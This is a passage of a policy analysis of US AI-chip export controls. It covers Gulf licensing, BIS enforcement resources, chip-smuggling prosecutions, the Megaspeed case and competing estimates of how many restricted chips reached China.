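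The absence of reported problems in the Emirates over five months is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. G42's first batch arrived only in May, and approved buyers don't file periodic reports that could reveal a discrepancy. For comparison, Megaspeed had been buying chips for more than two years by the time lawmakers wrote their letter.

### What the November rule changed

The November 2026 rule kept the approved list. Holland & Knight describes the licence requirement for the Emirates as new, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the July arrangement. Both descriptions are fair. BIS had to write the requirement into the regulations again because the earlier version relied on the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was deleting, but the new wording leaves approved buyers no worse off. MGX gained little from being promised favourable review, since every unlisted Emirati buyer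 now has a presumption of approval.

The remote-access control matters more. Just Security had warned in July that, without licences, nothing would limit Chinese companies' use of data centres in the Emirates. Since 19 November, G42 has needed a licence to give restricted users access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. That is about 2% of the number of chips approved in 2025 (35,000), and a smaller share of their computing power because the GB300 is faster than the H100. The new control replaces much of the lost protection, though BIS now depends on G42 and its suppliers to identify the customers.

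The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The Emirates would lose a lot if it did, but Washington would find it awkward to downgrade a country that hosts American forces and invests heavily in American AI companies.

As a result, the rules for American companies vary by company and location. A small American cloud company outside the eight needs a licence to receive chips in Abu Dhabi, but not in Johor if its supplier files monthly reports. Amazon's supplier has to file those reports for chips sent to Johor but not for chips sent to Abu Dhabi.

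### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia got the same number of chips on the same day but has stayed under licensing, so BIS can still attach conditions to each sale. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. It was allowed 35,000 chips, about 6% of the three-year total of 600,000 it had advertised.

Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, about five months before G42's first batch reached the Emirates. Both companies needed licences at the time, so something other than the licence requirement held up G42's chips after approval. Humain's plans have looked less certain since then. Just Security reports that Humain's executives struggled to give specifics about them in a May 2026 podcast interview, and that Saudi officials had begun to stress using AI over training new models.

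Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same terms as the Emirates, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one partner over the others. Saudi Arabia would have a reasonable case, since it signed a similar agreement and accepted the same conditions in November 2025. But BIS gave the Emirates' part in the war as a reason for upgrading them, and Saudi Arabia could not claim the same part.

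## Do inspections and customer checks catch diverted chips?

When the US government stops licensing sales to a buyer, as it did for G42, it depends on sellers and inspectors to notice if the chips end up somewhere else. American officials and sellers' compliance staff have spotted several large suspected diversions, but in most cases hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips had already gone. In the best-known case, Megaspeed, deliveries seem to have continued after Nvidia barred the customer.

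### The chain from chip maker to end user

Most AI chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and a server maker such as Super Micro Computer or Dell builds them into servers. The server maker sells the servers to a data centre operator, directly or through a distributor. The operator uses the servers itself or rents them out, so the end user may never have dealt with Nvidia or the server maker.

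Someone is supposed to carry out a check at each step:

| Step | Who checks | What they check | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker sells to server maker | The chip maker | Whether the server maker may buy, and which customer the servers are for | The server maker |
| Server maker sells to distributor or data centre | The server maker's compliance staff | Who owns the buyer, its business records, and whether it has room for the servers | Mostly the buyer, sometimes a site visit |
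| Distributor sells to data centre | The distributor | The buyer's signed promise not to pass the servers to forbidden users | The buyer |
| Data centre rents to end user | The data centre | Who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips | The end user |
| Goods cross a border | Customs officers | Whether the contents match the declaration | The exporter, unless officers open the boxes |
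| Before or after any of these sales | BIS | Whether the buyer is genuine and still has the goods | The buyer, other records and officers' own visits |

Most of these checks rely on information from the company that would be hiding a diversion, which is their main weakness (last column).

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check, a pre-licence check while it considers an application and a post-shipment verification after delivery, according to the Commerce Department's internal watchdog (OIG, 2026). If a sale needs no licence, no application prompts a pre-licence check. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could therefore buy thousands of H100s before any American official had looked at its premises, though BIS could still visit later, as it did with Megaspeed.

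### What BIS has to work with

BIS, which polices American exports of dual-use (civilian and military) technology, had a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013. Funded positions can be vacant, and staff losses since 2024 had cut the actual headcount to about 430 before any new hiring.

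Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that BIS had only 12 export control officers in other countries in June 2025. According to a proposed amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), these officers made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. With 12 officers, that is about 117 checks each, or more than two a week, on top of their work with foreign governments and companies. BIS also processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, about 32 for every check, not counting sales that needed no licence.

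In 2025 BIS asked Congress for $303 million, partly to raise the number of officers abroad to 30, and got about three-quarters of it. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it has asked for $450 million, including funding for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 export control officers abroad. Sources disagree about whether the 1,077 positions in the request are a total or an increase. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* treats them as a total, which is more plausible because the additions BIS itemised come to only about 425.

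Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This may be true of cases against large American companies, but it is less likely in a case against a shell company in Kuala Lumpur, which may have no money left by the time anyone fines it.

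More staff would also need better procedures. In a May 2026 report on BIS's enforcement of the controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks. It also found that staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check, or complete enforcement action when officers could not verify where goods were. In its June audit of China and Hong Kong, the OIG found that officers verified less than 1% of the items exported there each year.

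Neither audit is about AI chips in South-east Asia. The 1% figure covers all kinds of goods, many of them cheap or harmless, so the low rate is not alarming in itself. The failure to follow up is more worrying, because the same bureau handles the checks on chips.

### Three prosecutions

On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, Hindustan Times reported. Three of the best-known cases are at different stages, and much of what prosecutors allege in them is still unproven.

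In December 2025 prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

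Prosecutors also charged two men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that Gong's associates bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and that workers then relabelled the chips in American warehouses and prepared them for export as generic computer parts. If this is right, the sellers' customer checks failed because the named buyer was not the real one. A licence requirement for Malaysia would not have affected a sale to a supposed American customer.

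Physical intervention worked better. Federal authorities detained one shipment, and the operation led to the seizure of chips worth more than $50 million, roughly a third of the value in Hsu's case. The share is smaller if some of the seized chips belonged to the other defendants.

A much larger case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who was then on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a South-east Asian company, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as the supposed end user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks in the spring of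 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and in August it said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know about the scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

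According to the indictment described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough space for the servers. It was sensible to check this, but the evidence came from people with an interest in the sales.

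Inspections did no better. In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors visited storage sites where, prosecutors say, the conspirators had put thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that were already in China. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Counting boxes and reading labels is a weak test when the buyer has had time to prepare. Unannounced visits, or having staff switch on some of the servers, would be a better test.

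The December inspection took place about seven months after the spring shipments, so even a perfect inspection could not have kept the servers out of China, though it could have shown that they were missing. The inspection did help the prosecution. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and the indictment also accuses Sun of lying to the Commerce officer.

The third case is still only an allegation. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to send restricted servers to China. According to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026), the alleged purchases took place in 2023 and 2024, when sellers could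 ship such servers to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence.

In January 2024 Lui allegedly forwarded a form in which a Malaysian company acknowledged that it could not send the servers on to restricted destinations. He then ordered 27 H100 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, and the packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At the same price, the $300 million in the headline would buy about 1,060 servers.

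The compliance form could record a buyer's promise but not enforce it. Payments to Earthmade were a better clue. Between January and October 2024, it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, and shipping companies do not normally pay for AI servers. The manufacturer could not see those payments, but Earthmade's bank could, and the indictment relies on bank records as well as emails.

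| Case | Value of the goods | When the exports allegedly took place | When the case became public | Proven | Still alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | At least $160 million in Hsu's case | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | Hsu and Hao Global's guilt | Charges against Gong and Yuan |
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, at least $510 million of it diverted in weeks | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | Sun's guilt | Charges against Liaw and Chang |
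| Earthmade | More than $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | Nothing yet | All the charges against Lui |

Prosecutors have brought other cases involving the same routes. CyberScoop reports that they charged four people in November 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Outlook India reports that Singapore's police have charged four people and four companies with fraud for allegedly telling suppliers such as Dell and Super Micro that Singaporean firms would be the end users. The charges concern these alleged false statements rather than shipments to China because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

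### How Megaspeed passed the sellers' checks

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that denies diverting chips to China, is the most complete test of the system. It went through customer screening, visits by officials and an inventory by a seller, and was officially blacklisted. American and Singaporean investigations continue, and prosecutors had not announced charges against the company by late November 2026.

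Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Shenzhen gaming business. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, acquired the unit in 2023 and renamed it. By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

Server makers that buy from Nvidia have to show that their large customers have three years of corporate records and are not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. NDTV, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that Chinese clients who had lost their supply turned to executives at a gaming company, who planned to buy an offshore shell company and present it as a cloud provider. An acquired company keeps its old records, so the three-year rule may have offered little protection. Huang also had Hong Kong residency and a clean corporate record.

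The ownership rule also misses companies that have no Chinese majority owner but depend on Chinese customers for revenue. Megaspeed's largest known customer belonged to Alibaba.

One of Megaspeed's suppliers also had Chinese links. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought many of its servers from Aivres, a California company partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Nvidia decided that Aivres met its compliance rules and kept supplying the company, but has since restricted those sales.

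Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had close personal ties to Alice Huang, who is not a relative. These ties raise the question of whether Nvidia's staff could judge this customer as strictly as any other. Nvidia's board has appointed an independent committee to investigate. In the week of 16 November 2026, House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

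### Two years of checks on Megaspeed

BIS noticed Megaspeed fairly early. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said they opened an investigation in 2024 after monitoring for possible chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. According to Mint, the New York Times reported that the investigation followed an official's visit to a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. Both accounts could be right.

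Servers still in their boxes are a good reason to ask questions, because they earn no revenue and are easy to move. They do not prove diversion, since an honest operator may be waiting for power or cooling. The official noticed the boxes by looking at the equipment instead of relying on the buyer's documents.

BIS did not ask Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed until May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and Singaporean police later carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The two departments have not disclosed what the agents found.

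Nvidia defended Megaspeed for some time. In October 2025 it denied that the company had ties to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). In mid-November it told Bloomberg that its checks of Megaspeed's inventory had found no chips out of place. Nvidia also said American officials had told it that it did not have to stop dealing with Megaspeed.

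*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises later Bloomberg findings that cast doubt on those inventory checks. Nvidia's count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through server makers was 50,000 too low, so an inventory that started from that count could not establish that nothing was missing. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing equipment, but it did not say how many chips it found there.

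Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says the ban remains in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but replacements would hardly account for that many new chips.

Contract records that Reuters obtained suggest the chips came from Aivres. They list a July 2025 order from the company for 249 GB300 "computing modules" at $804 million, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals*. That is about $3.2 million per module, a plausible price for one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips. If the modules are racks, the order was for 17,928 chips. The November imports match about 98% of both the order's chip count and its price, so they were probably the delivery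 of this order.

If so, the order went through a server maker a month after Nvidia had barred the customer. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses server makers' orders that name Megaspeed as the customer. The block therefore depends on server makers reporting the true customer. Alternatively, Aivres might already have had the chips, or the July entry might record the approval of an older order.

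The imports may have been legal. In November 2025 sellers could ship chips to Malaysia without a licence unless they knew of a forbidden user or use, and BIS had not yet put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which binds every supplier of goods under American export rules. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, but that list bound only Nvidia. BIS added Megaspeed, its owner, its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries and an Alibaba subsidiary to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's listing.

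BIS may have waited partly to avoid disturbing the criminal investigation, which the Justice Department later led, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list and questioned whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Nvidia can fairly reply that the government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 but had left sales to it legal.

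### Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba

The Reuters records contain 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. Many involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Two entries from March 2025 concern refundable deposits by Apex, one of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and the other of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both entries amend an agreement that runs to March 2028.

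The $13.3 billion overstates the size of the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the required licences. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* adds that the records do not show hardware reaching China.

They do show that Megaspeed planned some of its capacity around a Chinese customer. One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, and one of Megaspeed's orders from Aivres is for 2,248 H200 servers. The match could be a coincidence, but Megaspeed appears to have bought these servers for Apex. A seller that had asked Megaspeed for its customer contracts would have quickly found the Alibaba connection.

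A rental contract may even be evidence against smuggling, because a company that has promised computing power in Malaysia or Indonesia needs to keep the chips there. Export rules did not fully cover such rentals at the time. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance and took some of their assets as security. A person familiar with the deals told The Business Times that such prepayments are common. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and it will contest the blacklisting.

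Megaspeed may have rented some of its chips to Chinese customers while keeping them in South-east Asia, and others may have left the region. Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026 and found rows of server racks without their chips, according to NDTV. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many chips went on to China over several weeks.

### The figure of 240,000 chips

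The technology news site The Information estimated that a network around Megaspeed had obtained at least 240,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, mostly H100s and H200s, worth about $7.5 billion. The evidence that these chips were smuggled into China, as many accounts say, is weaker than readers might assume from the size of the estimate.

According to Outlook India, The Information described two routes: shipping chips to China and supplying Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-east Asia. The 240,000 chips may therefore not all have entered China. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

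The total may also count some chips twice. Mint reports that it includes $4.6 billion of chips through Megaspeed and $2 billion through Speedmatrix. But the Financial Times found that Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025, so the two amounts could overlap. The rest came from other companies in the alleged network.

| Figure | What it counts | Who reported it | What it leaves open |
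|---|---|---|---|
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported by Megaspeed's affiliates, 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg | Where the hardware is now |
| $4.6 billion | Speedmatrix's imports from one American server maker, December 2024 to December 2025 | Financial Times | How much of it overlaps with Bloomberg's figure |
| More than $4.8 billion | Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips since June 2024 | Members of Congress | Where the chips are now |
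| 17,544 chips, about $787 million | GB300s imported in November 2025 | Bloomberg | How they got past Nvidia's "no sell" list |
| $13.3 billion | 110 contract approvals, including deposits and loans | Reuters | Which deals went through |
| At least 240,000 chips, about $7.5 billion | Chips obtained by the wider network since 2023 | The Information | How many physically entered China |

According to the Greek site Dnews, Nvidia says its policy is to comply with export controls and that it has given Washington the documents it requested about Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it conducts legitimate business and follows American export rules. On 12 November 2026 the company announced that a US law firm would inventory all of Megaspeed's chips. The inventory could settle much of the argument if the firm publishes its findings and checks its count against purchase records from the server makers as well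 as Megaspeed's own books.

### Penalties and tip-offs

Checks deter smugglers only if the likely punishment outweighs the profit. Federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate the export controls, but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has told Congress that penalties are getting tougher. He called those before the Trump administration "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

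CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million for export enforcement. CNAS recommended that chip companies and distributors investigate buyers more thoroughly and that BIS require notice of chip exports and resales. The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 partly meet these recommendations.

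CNAS also proposed paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial fraud. The SEC's programme has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011, with each award between 10% and 30% of the penalty. Smuggling on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case needs drivers, warehouse staff, brokers and accountants, any of whom could report it without relying on the buyer's paperwork. But a whistleblower gets nothing from a fine that nobody can collect, so the reward would work best against companies with assets in the United States.

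### What the known cases can prove

Six official investigations are evidence that the checks sometimes work, but they don't show how often, because the total number of smuggling schemes is unknown. The authorities could have caught half of 12 large schemes or 5% of 120.

The number of smuggling networks is probably larger than six. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* cites 2024 reporting by The Information that found at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Prosecutors may since have charged some of the same people, so the six and the eight can't be added together.

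Known cases also come to light late. Gatekeeper became public about 14 months after the first exports in Hsu's case. The Super Micro charges came nearly two and a half years after the alleged scheme began in October 2023, and Earthmade's owner was still free about two years after the last payments prosecutors listed. Investigators often know about a scheme well before they announce charges, as they did with Megaspeed, but chips can keep leaving until someone stops the sales.

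This delay makes it hard to judge the checks in use now. Smugglers who started in 2026 may not appear in court until 2028. A rise in prosecutions in 2026 mostly reflects smuggling from 2023 to 2025 and how hard the government has been looking for it. The average delay is also too optimistic because it leaves out undiscovered schemes.

The cases that become public may not be typical, because very large ones are easier to notice. For example, a customer attracts attention when it orders far more servers than it has room for. Sending a few dozen servers through several companies leaves compliance staff much less evidence.

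Court records, however, cannot show how many buyers gave up because of the checks. The Super Micro conspirators seem to have taken inspections seriously, since they allegedly went as far as using thousands of replica servers to get past them. Checks that make smuggling slower and more expensive can reduce it even if they rarely lead to an arrest.

BIS could better estimate how many buyers divert chips by choosing some of its end-use checks at random. Checks aimed at suspicious buyers find more diversion but reveal little about other buyers. If 3% of buyers were diverting chips, 100 random visits would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of finding none of them. A hundred clean visits would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the share was below 3%, provided that officers confirmed the servers were real. A hundred visits would be about 7% of the number of checks BIS made in fiscal 2024.

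## How many restricted chips have reached China?

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China, because smugglers do not report what they move and American officials can do little to look for the chips once they are there. CNAS points out that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers traced smuggled chips in Russian weapons using wreckage that Ukrainian soldiers collected, but nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over a smuggled server.

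There is little physical evidence. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre was one it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte identified the rack by its serial numbers and says the customer had signed a promise not to resell to restricted destinations. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in about six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

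Estimates of the total run to hundreds of thousands of chips, and nearly all of each estimate is inferred. Some count chips and others count H100-equivalents, which can give very different numbers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts an older A100 as about 0.3 of an H100, an H20 as about 0.15 and a newer B200 as about 2.5.

### Multiplying sellers by sales

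In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would get more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. In their main model, shell companies buy chips in third countries and pass them to dealers in China. Journalists and the researchers had each found about 70 online sellers, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. The middle of those ranges, in proportional terms, is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year.

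The estimate depends far more on sales per seller than on the number of sellers, and nobody has measured how many chips a typical seller sells. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, but the estimate allows for much more because some single orders had reached 2,000 to 4,800 chips. With 70 sellers, 200 chips each would total 14,000, and 12,000 each would total 840,000.

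A second model covers cloud companies that act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting at least 40% of them. CNAS gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route in addition to the first. That estimate now looks low, at least for 2025, because the alleged Super Micro scheme resembles this route.

As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implies a total of about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). This is weak support because the averages come from one forum, some listings were probably fake, and several brokers may have advertised the same stock. However, the biggest deals probably never appeared online.

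### Counting cases and scaling up

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate averages two models, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains and one of chips on sale in China. The two results should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

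The diversion model starts from allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so about 89% of the total comes from two largely unproven cases. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, as did between none and all of the Megaspeed chips missing from an Nvidia inventory. It then multiplies the result by about 80%, in case the reports are exaggerated, and divides by about 25%, its estimate of the share of smuggling that has come to light.

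Using the middle of each range, the sum looks like this:

- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000
- all other cases: about 30,000
- total after the cut for exaggeration: 192,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000
- scaled up for undetected smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000. The assumed detection rate affects the estimate most. The same sum gives about 1.5 million with a rate of 10%, and about 255,000 with 60%. The 25% rate comes from studies of other crimes, which estimate that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The analogy is sensible, but it may overstate how many chips went undetected. The largest schemes are the easiest to spot, so the authorities may have found well over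 a quarter of the chips even if they found only a quarter of the schemes.

The resale model follows the CNAS method, using the same range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range for 2025. It allows for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and the Financial Times reported that one dealer had sold nearly $400 million of chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

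Averaging the two models gives a narrower range than either gives alone. That would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but both models depend heavily on the same journalism, and five cases appear in both lists. The range should probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Trade records that disagree

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on counting dealers. In September 2026, researchers compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025, as listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

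Smugglers have a reason to create this kind of gap. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so an importer can declare servers honestly on arrival, while an honest declaration in Malaysia would invite questions. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) gives an example from that October, when customs officers in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport found 30 AI servers declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country.

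There are also innocent explanations:

- Customs services usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. China could count a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as Malaysian, while Malaysia counted it as an export to Singapore.
- Lawful cargo passing through a free trade zone may not appear in the host country's export figures.
- Some of the servers may have held chips that China could legally buy, including the H20 until April 2025, or no AI chips at all.
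- Import values usually include freight and insurance, though this normally adds only a few per cent.
- Traders make mistakes, or declare invented values.

Poor paperwork is common in this trade. Some shipments C4ADS studied listed suspiciously round values and no weight or freight cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Trade figures have also misled people. CNAS took Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue as a sign that many of those chips were going to China. But Nvidia later said that products billed to Singapore almost always ship elsewhere, and that American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre sales billed there in one quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

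If the whole $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers, it would amount to about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the H100 and Super Micro cases on Epoch AI's list. That is about a quarter of the 660,000 median, or less. The method covers only one country and one type of goods, so the rest could have gone by other routes or under other descriptions. The median may also be too high.

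### Adding up all of China's computing power

Another approach is to estimate China's total computing power and work out how much smuggling is needed to explain it. Two ChinaTalk writers did this independently in 2026, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

Aqib Zakaria estimated China's supply of AI chips by adding 460,000 from legal purchases of foreign chips, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and about 1.03 million rented abroad, according to ChinaTalk. His overall range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The smuggling figure combines the CNAS median for 2024 with 312,000 for 2025 from a similar simulation. The 2025 simulation had given 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public.

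Nick Corvino's companion article in ChinaTalk bases its estimate on demand. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Corvino estimates that deployed chips work about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 for these uses. Training new models takes about 128,000 more, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because the others are in transit, idle or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents bought.

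The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the 20% is a guess. At 30% the total falls to 1.9 million, and at 10% it rises to 5.6 million. Zakaria's other three sources come to about 2.4 million, so Corvino's central figure leaves about 400,000 for smuggling. His low figure is smaller than those three sources combined, and his high one leaves 3.2 million. We can't use the demand method to estimate how much smuggling there has been, though it suggests that the supply total is plausible.

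### Estimates that share evidence

| Estimate | Period | Middle | Range | Evidence it shares with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | News reports on sellers |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS figure for 2024; Super Micro case |
| Epoch AI, diversion | 2024 and 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million | Super Micro and Megaspeed cases |
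| Epoch AI, resale | 2024 and 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million | CNAS seller numbers and sales |
| Epoch AI, trade records | 2024 and 2025 | $3.2 billion of servers | Not given | None, but possibly the same chips |

These are rival estimates of the same chips, so adding them would count the chips several times. The similarity between three of them doesn't mean much, since ChinaTalk and the resale model both build on CNAS. The customs figures are separate evidence, but the servers behind the gap may well include some from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases.

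The evidence is fairly strong that smugglers had moved at least roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and the most likely figure is several hundred thousand. Estimates above a million depend almost entirely on the assumption that investigators have found only a small part of the trade. None of the estimates covers 2026.

### Smuggled chips beside China's other sources

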